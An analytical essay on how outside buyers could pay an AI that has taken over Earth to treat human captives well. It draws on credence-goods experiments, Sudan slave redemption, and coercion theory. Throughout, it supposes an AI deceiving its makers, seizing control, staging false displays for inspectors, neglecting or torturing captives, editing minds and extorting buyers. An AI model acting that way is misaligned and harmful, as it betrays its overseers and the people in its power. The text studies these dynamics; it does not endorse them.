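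Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain that economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. One covers car repairs, where the owner can tell whether the car runs but not whether it needed all the new parts. The other covers tuna caught without harming dolphins, where the buyer knows what she wants but can't tell from the fish whether she got it. Captive welfare is like the tuna, because the captives experience the treatment and the buyer doesn't. A civilisation could buy good treatment for a million years without learning anything from its purchases, so m is zero unless it also inspects the captives or gets news from somewhere else.

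Dulleck and colleagues tested the car-repair kind in an experiment with 936 students, who traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had an even chance of needing a cheap service or an expensive one, but only the seller knew which. A sufficient service was worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap service cost the seller 2 to provide, and the expensive one cost 6. Sellers set a price for each, and buyers decided whether to trade. Afterwards, buyers could tell whether the service had been sufficient, but not whether they had needed the expensive one.

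The researchers varied four conditions. Liability required sellers to provide a sufficient service. Verifiability, in the narrow sense used here, required them to charge for the service they had actually provided. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had met before, but not learn how those sellers had treated other buyers. Competition let buyers choose among the four sellers. The researchers tried all 16 combinations, seven of which appear below.

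| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Buyers given the cheap service when they needed the expensive one | Possible gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Ruled out | 84% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | Ruled out | 81% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |

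(The middle column counts only buyers who traded and needed the expensive service.)

Liability made by far the largest difference. In theory, verifiability should have worked equally well, because sellers could win customers by setting prices that earned the same profit on both services, leaving no reason to cheat. But sellers hardly ever set such prices, and most made the cheap service more profitable and then provided it.

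Reputation attracted more customers when there were no other safeguards, but it didn't make sellers significantly less likely to provide too little. Dulleck and colleagues suggest it may have made buyers too trusting. Competition lowered prices and increased trade without making sellers more honest. Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues had found much larger benefits from reputation, perhaps because buyers in them always found out when a seller had cheated them.

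Even with no safeguards, about a quarter of the sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds. But the sellers were students, who may have felt guilty about cheating each other, and an AI that cares only about payment would feel no guilt.

The experiment probably makes reputation look more useful than it would be for captives, since the students at least learned when a service had failed them. Liability, the most effective remedy in the experiment, would be hard to copy because nobody can impose it on an AI that rules a planet. The closest equivalent is a commitment that the AI writes into its own code, which the buyer would have to verify. Verifiability failed in the experiment, which should worry a buyer who can see what care the AI provides but not what care people need. If an AI says that a sick woman needs only painkillers, the buyer may be able to confirm that she got them without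 knowing that she needed surgery. The buyer, rather than the AI, could at least set the prices, so that the AI makes the same profit from either treatment.

### Trust between AI agents

The buyer may be an AI too. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how much AI models check a partner whose mistakes they never see directly. Three copies of a model and a simple program had to escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each of the four players knew one part. A player could pay one of its four coins to check another part, or it could enter a password, but a wrong password killed whoever entered it. If nobody entered one, the game killed a player at random.

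The game never announced that the fourth player had given a wrong answer. The other players could infer it only when someone who had checked got a different answer, or when a player died after entering the password. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games, so that a model's natural caution wouldn't be mistaken for distrust.

When the fourth player was always right, four of the six models learned to check 60 to 85 per cent less. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two smaller models, barely changed, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from games in which nobody risked entering a password. After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly checked the player responsible, while the two Claude models checked everyone more. Two failures in a row also caused more suspicion than two failures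 several games apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the unreliable player after consecutive failures, compared with 24 per cent after separated ones.

The samples were small, with five runs of the reliable partner for each model and ten of each pattern of failures. The partner also followed a script, so it couldn't exploit the others' trust as an AI that sells captives could. Suppose a buyer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering neglect at first, but checks less as the AI builds a clean record, until the chance is 2 per cent. The δ needed then rises from 0.82 to 0.96. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would treat people well until the buyer trusted it and then start to neglect them. A buyer can avoid this by committing to its inspections in advance.

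A buyer who looks for clusters of failures could also miss neglect that the AI spreads thinly over the centuries. In Chen's game, a wrong answer could eventually kill someone who relied on it, but a buyer who wrongly trusts the AI suffers no harm that would reveal the mistake.

### Showing other civilisations that the AI keeps its word

An AI might treat its human captives well even if nobody pays it directly to do so. If it expects to meet other civilisations, it may want them to believe that it keeps agreements, and its treatment of people who can't fight back could be part of the evidence. The captives would then benefit from trade that has nothing to do with them.

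Nate Soares replies that such partners matter only in proportion to what they can offer. He imagines an AI playing a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever the AI does, so the AI defects. But if nine in ten of its possible opponents are agents who cooperate only with those who would also cooperate with the rock, the AI does better to cooperate with the rock. Captives are in much the same position as the rock, because they can't punish the AI themselves. Soares adds that the AI would weigh its partners by wealth, not by number, and he expects few of the rich ones to care how it treats the helpless.

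Suppose good treatment costs the AI 9 more than neglect, and a hundred civilisations would each give it an extra 0.05 in trade if they knew it treated its captives well. The total is only 5, so the AI neglects its captives. If each would give an extra 0.2, the total is 20, and the AI treats them well. But if only three in ten civilisations would find out about neglect, the AI would lose only 6 in trade, so it neglects its captives.

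Decent treatment may take only a billionth of the AI's resources, so modest interest from rich civilisations could be enough to motivate it. But because good treatment takes so little, it is also weak evidence of honesty. A dishonest AI that hoped to cheat its partners out of galaxies would give up a billionth of its resources to look trustworthy. If everyone understands this, treating the captives well does little to win partners' trust, and the AI has less reason to do it.

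It is also unclear what good treatment shows about an AI. An AI that promised people freedom and gave it to them has kept its word, but one that lied to its makers, seized the planet and then treated them kindly has shown mercy, which doesn't mean it would honour a border treaty. Other civilisations may care mainly about how the AI deals with equals who can retaliate.

They may also have better evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that advanced AIs could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. The captives would then be unnecessary as a demonstration. This seems less certain between strangers, because an AI that opens its mind could expose itself to attack, and it may not know whether the other side is clever enough to fake what it reveals. An AI could display a thriving human population without exposing its mind.

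But the AI could stage the display, as the SS did at Theresienstadt, and visitors who cared only whether the AI was dangerous might not look further. The captives would be better protected if some visitors cared about them for their own sake and told the others what they found.

### Reputation when no news can travel

None of this works directly under acausal separation. Buyers in different branches can't see what the AI has done or tell each other about it, so they can't update a label or boycott a known cheat. Because the chance of discovery is zero, the condition for repeated dealing fails for every δ.

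The buyers can still predict the AI's conduct, so its reputation depends on what they can work out about it. This could produce something like a boycott without any communication. A civilisation that wants to trade with the AI over something else might refuse if it predicts that the AI tortures its captives. If many civilisations independently follow this policy, the AI risks losing trade with all of them.

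Such a boycott works only if each civilisation's prediction depends on what the AI does. Suppose ten civilisations would each withhold trade worth 5 if they predicted neglect, and neglect makes each of them 20 percentage points more likely to predict it. Neglect then loses the AI an average of 10 in trade, more than the 9 it saves. If only four can predict neglect that well and the other six's predictions don't depend on it, the average loss is 4, so the AI neglects its captives. The AI could also keep its word only to those able to read its mind, as in Soares's example of the hidden password, so the other six would need to care about conduct they can't predict.

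Predictors also lack the main advantage of a community that shares news, which is that one member's discovery can correct everyone else's mistake. If all ten civilisations rely on the same wrong theory of what makes an AI kind, they will all trust the same cruel AI, and no victim's report will reach them.

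## Contracts that need less checking, and when not to buy

A buyer that can't rely on inspections or predictions could ask for something easier to confirm than good treatment. The simplest such term requires the AI to hand over the captives.

### Taking delivery

Aliens who meet the AI could take the captives away and look after them. They would then only need to check the condition the captives arrive in. This works particularly well for stored brain scans. Storage already uses about as few resources as any treatment could, so an AI that has promised to store and deliver scans has almost nothing to gain by treating them worse. Storage may also be a safer way to reach a kind buyer than living under the AI for a million years.

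The aliens still couldn't tell whether the AI had secretly run the scans, edited them or kept copies. If they asked for living people instead, many generations could suffer before the last one arrived in good health. Similarly, when Britain paid for landing convicts healthy, the convicts still spent months in irons on the way.

A buyer in another branch can't receive the captives itself, but it could name a custodian in their branch, such as a kind civilisation not far from Earth. The buyer would reward the AI for handing the people over, so it would have to predict a single handover rather than ages of treatment. A custodian that already cares about people needs no reward to treat them well. But the buyer can't observe the custodian either, so it has to predict that the custodian exists and is kind.

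### Paying only after delivery

A buyer that pays on delivery can't lose its money to a seller who delivers nobody, but it still has to tell whether it has received the people it is paying for. Groups that bought people out of slavery in Sudan in the 1990s found this hard even in person.

Sudan's government had been fighting rebels in the south since 1983. It armed militias from the Baggara, a group of Arab cattle-herding tribes, who raided villages of the Dinka people and carried off women and children to work without pay. From 1995, Christian Solidarity International (CSI), a Swiss-based group, paid Arab traders to bring them back. In *My Career Redeeming Slaves* (1999), Eibner describes how he ran the programme. In April 1999, one trader arrived with 316 people. Eibner and a colleague counted them, checked some of their names against a list, and paid the trader about $50 per person, the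 price of two goats. Eibner also interviewed some of the 316 at length.

In February 2002 the journalist Declan Walsh reported in *The great slave scam* that many such exchanges were staged. Rebel officials gathered local villagers, coached the children in stories of abduction, and recruited soldiers or passing traders to play the slave dealers. Mario Riva, an Italian missionary who spoke Dinka, came across a CSI exchange and recognised some of his parishioners. Riva said that when Eibner asked whether a villager had been in captivity, the interpreter instead asked the villager whether he had suffered in the war. The villager said yes, and the interpreter told Eibner a story of abduction by Arabs.

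CSI denied that anyone had fooled it, and Walsh accepted that some of the people were genuine, though nobody could say how many. CSI officials said in an account on ReliefWeb that they photographed everyone they freed so that traders couldn't capture and sell the same person again, but a photograph couldn't show whether someone had ever been a captive. An American student who went on two of the trips thought the stories were too consistent to be a hoax, although coaching would also make them consistent. Relief agencies in the south had better evidence, because they had seen no sudden demand for extra food or medicine even though CSI said it had freed more than 64,000 people.

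A register of missing people would have helped. Human Rights Watch's *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002) notes that foreign groups bought people without consulting one, and that a research project was only then starting to compile such a list. Estimates of how many people were still in slavery ranged from 7,000 (Save the Children) to 200,000 (CSI).

Aliens would be even easier to deceive, because they would probably depend on the AI to translate human languages. If they paid for each person delivered, the AI could grow people shortly before the aliens arrived and teach them a false history.

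### Land and self-government

A buyer could also pay for the captives to have their own territory, as in the offer that *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes. If people have their own farms and hospitals, the AI saves nothing by cutting their rations. It can gain only by taking the land back or interfering with how they live, and an invasion is easier to notice than slow neglect. A buyer with good enough telescopes could check that the Earth still had oceans, forests and lit cities, which would rule out keeping everyone in a sealed shelter. If the terms also gave people a transmitter, the buyer could withhold payment if it went silent, though the AI might imitate the signal.

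A telescope wouldn't show who really governs the territory. The AI could install a human dictator who did what it wanted and call this self-government. People left entirely alone can also start wars or let the poor starve, so a buyer who cares about welfare rather than freedom may not get the outcome it wanted. Preserving the Earth also takes far more resources than running uploads, so the buyer has to offer much more in exchange for a term that is easier to check.

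### Captives who can withhold something

People may not need a buyer to protect them if the AI wants something from them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a paperclip-making AI that wants zinc, which humans own. The AI buys the zinc if humans can punish theft and would lose more by tolerating it than by punishing it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

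An AI too strong to punish may still have rivals. If people can move to a rival's territory, it takes only some of their zinc so that they stay. An AI without rivals also has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards. In both cases it takes a moderate share if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here S is what the AI gets by seizing everything at once, s is what it then gets in each later period, and T is what it gets in every period by taking a moderate share. As before, δ is the weight it gives to income one period later. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects AIs to be this patient because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan. Such an AI might commit to a fixed tax so that people feel safe enough to produce more.

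In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so humans make just enough zinc to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, but it may pay humans in advance to make more. It does so if β ≥ I/E, where E is its gain from the trade, I is what it would earn by ignoring humans, and β is the weight it gives to income that arrives after the zinc is made. If E is 20 and I is 15, β must be at least 0.75. A less patient AI ignores humans, who are left with barely enough to live on.

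This protects people's output more than their welfare. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved humans would give them food, healthcare and education if these increased production, and would avoid torture if it reduced production. By the same reasoning, it would torture them if torture increased production. An AI that can edit minds also doesn't need to pay people who refuse to work, since it can make them want to work.

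The model fails if the captives produce nothing the AI wants. E then falls below I, so I/E is greater than 1 and no β is high enough. The AI ignores the captives, which is harmless only if they aren't using land or energy that it wants. Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI to limit the damage, an idea from the economist Ronald Coase, but people who have nothing the AI wants can't pay it. Thompson also argues that a superior AI might still leave zinc to humans because it has more valuable uses for its own processors. That would give humans work, but what they produced might not be worth the land and energy they used.

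If there is an outside buyer, captives are worth whatever it pays for them, but they gain bargaining power only if they control some of that payment. If several AIs ruled neighbouring territories, the buyer could pay whichever one people chose to live under, and the AIs would have to compete for them. The captives would do much of the checking, but the buyer would still need to know that they were free to leave and that the AIs hadn't agreed to treat everyone equally badly. If there were a single AI, the buyer could pay only for uploads that were able to pause themselves, so that a miserable upload could stop the payments. The AI could defeat this by editing the uploads until none of them wanted to pause.

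### When to refuse

Some risk of bad treatment remains under all these terms, and a badly kept captive may be worse off than one the AI never kept. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a probability w of good treatment. Compared with there being no captives, it values well-treated captives at V and counts badly treated ones as a harm of D. If it has to pay the price whatever happens, it should buy only if

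wV − (1 − w)D > price.

If V is 100, D is 50 and the price is 30, w must exceed 80/150, or about 53 per cent, for the purchase to be worthwhile. At 50 per cent, the captives are worth only 25 on average, which is less than the price. Whether to buy depends heavily on what the buyer cares about.

| What the buyer cares about | Value if treated well | Value if treated badly | w needed at a price of 30 |
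|---|---|---|---|
| Survival alone | 100 | 100 | Any |
| Both survival and welfare | 100 | −50 | More than 53% |
| Mainly preventing suffering | 100 | −1,000 | More than 94% |

A buyer that cares only whether the captives survive will pay even if it is certain the AI will neglect them all. A buyer that thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture should refuse unless it is practically certain the AI will treat them well.

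Paying only after good treatment lowers the required w less than one might expect. If the buyer could always tell how the AI had treated people, the buyer would keep its 30 whenever the AI treated them badly, and the required w would fall from 53 to about 42 per cent. It wouldn't fall further because withholding the money doesn't undo the suffering. But paying this way also gives the AI a reason to behave well, which raises w itself.

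The rule also assumes that the AI would keep no captives without payment. If it would keep them anyway, refusing to pay spares no one, and the buyer should ask how much payment improves the captives' chance of good treatment. Moving captives from bad treatment to good is worth V + D, or 150, so a price of 30 is worth paying if it raises w by more than 20 percentage points. Raising w from 10 to 35 per cent would justify the price, even though 35 per cent fails the original test, but raising it from 80 to 90 per cent would not.

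### How buying affects supply

A buyer's offer can also change how many captives there are. Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger used supply and demand to study this effect in *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption*. When charities start buying people's freedom, the price rises, so slaveholders keep fewer people but raiders capture more.

A textbook example, Cowen and Tabarrok's *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, illustrates this with numbers. Slaveholders initially buy 1,000 people at $15 each. When charities start buying people to free them, the price rises to $30, slaveholders buy only 600, and traffickers supply 2,200. The charities free the other 1,600, but 1,200 of those would never have lost their freedom without the charities, so only 400 fewer people remain in slavery. Because 1,200 more people are captured, the charities do more harm than good if capture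 alone is more than a third as bad as the slavery that follows.

Raiders in Sudan killed men, raped women and burned villages when they took captives, so Rogers and Swinnerton (2004), in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, urge great caution about buying people there. They are less worried about places where traffickers trick people into travelling with them and the worst treatment comes later, because a charity might free those people before it begins.

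Rogers and Swinnerton showed that buying captives can make raiding more profitable even if the price doesn't change. In their model, raiders need time to find customers. A raider with a 1 in 12 chance of a sale each month waits a year on average. If charities double that chance, the average wait falls to six months. Defenders of the purchases in Sudan therefore proved little by pointing out that the price had stayed at about $50 after foreign groups arrived.

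Even so, fewer people end up in lasting slavery in this model, because the charities free more people than the extra raids capture. But charities that pay only the going price don't free anyone who was already working for a slaveholder, since the person's labour is worth more than that to the slaveholder. Offering slightly more than the labour is worth would bring slaveholders into the market as sellers. It might also reduce raiding, because raiders would have more competition.

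Nobody knows what the purchases did to raiding in Sudan. CSI said that raids had declined since 1998 while it was freeing more people. However, the rebels had started arming Dinka herders in 1999, and Eibner attributed that year's decline mainly to better rebel defences. Human Rights Watch said that nobody kept systematic records of captures. It opposed foreign purchases partly because they could undermine local truces, in which the Baggara stopped raiding in return for dry-season grazing on Dinka land.

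UNICEF called the purchases "absolutely intolerable". A commission funded by the American government, quoted in Middle East Forum's *Chattel Slavery in Sudan*, said that nobody should be paid to release an abducted person. Captives' families mostly welcomed the foreigners' help, though some complained that it raised the price they had to pay themselves.

An AI that has taken over can't increase the number of humans who were alive at the takeover. Supply is similarly fixed in Cowen and Tabarrok's *Slave Redemption Works Best When the Supply Curve for Slaves Is Perfectly Inelastic*, where charities buy 800 people and slavery falls by the same number. But an AI can also grow new people and copy uploads, perhaps with very few resources, so a buyer who pays for each captive could enormously increase the number of captives. It would be safer to pay only for the people alive at the takeover and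 the children they freely choose to have.

The buyer should also avoid basing the price it pays on how much relief it brings. In the earlier example, moving people from bad treatment to good was worth 150. If the AI makes their lives worse, raising D from 50 to 200, the same move is worth 300, and the AI can ask for twice as much. A fixed price for good treatment removes this incentive to treat them worse.

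Rogers and Swinnerton suggest that another approach to consider in Sudan is paying the raiders not to raid. A buyer could similarly reward AIs that never take captives, but it would also be paying AIs that never meant to take any.

### Trade or threat

An AI that makes people miserable in order to sell relief is making a threat rather than offering a trade. Which of the two it is doing depends on what it would have done if no buyer had existed. If it would have killed everyone but keeps them alive and well for money, the offer helps them. But if it would have left them alone and tortures them because somebody will pay it to stop, they would have been better off without any buyers.

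Philosophers have proposed other comparisons. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, explains that Nozick compared a proposal with the normal course of events. Harry Frankfurt thought this was unreliable because a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed subtracting what the person making the proposal contributes.

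To decide whether to pay, the buyer has to compare the AI's offer with what would happen to the captives if the buyer didn't exist. The normal course of events is a poor baseline because an AI takeover isn't normal. A world without the AI is a poor baseline too. The captives would be free in that world, so anything the AI offered would look like extortion, even an offer that saved their lives.

Suppose the buyer values painless death at 0 and misery at −50, and the AI would otherwise kill everyone painlessly. If the AI offers good lives worth 100 for 30, a buyer known to accept such offers gains 70. If it instead makes people miserable and asks for 30 to end their lives painlessly, a buyer known to pay loses 30. A buyer known never to pay for this loses nothing, because the AI would have no reason to make anyone miserable.

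The AI might also hold captives on someone else's behalf. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions that another party could pay an AI to carry out threats against humans, which would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. A civilisation that announces how much it cares about captives therefore makes those captives more valuable as hostages.

A buyer that can't observe the captives has to predict both how the AI treats them and what it would have done if there were no buyers. Even a buyer that could watch them would have to predict the second. If the buyer predicts that the captives are miserable, the AI may be saving on their upkeep, or it may be hurting them so that someone will pay it to stop. Torture uses resources that neglect would save, so an AI that treats people worse than it would if it were only saving resources may expect somebody to pay for their relief, though it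 could also be cruel for its own reasons.

A buyer who could simulate the AI could train one copy to believe in buyers and another to believe there are none, much as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. If the first copy hurt people and the second didn't, the first copy's cruelty would probably be a threat. But the buyer would first have to guess which AI to simulate, and the training might not convince the second copy that there are no buyers.

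Buying and refusing can both be serious mistakes. Suppose ten AIs would make their captives suffer whether or not buyers existed, and the buyer pays each of them 30 to end suffering that it counts as −50. It gains 20 from each, or 200 in total. Each additional AI that makes people suffer only because of the offer costs the buyer 30. If there are seven of these, the buyer loses 210, which is more than it gained. It would have done better to refuse everyone, but then the captives of the first ten would go on suffering.
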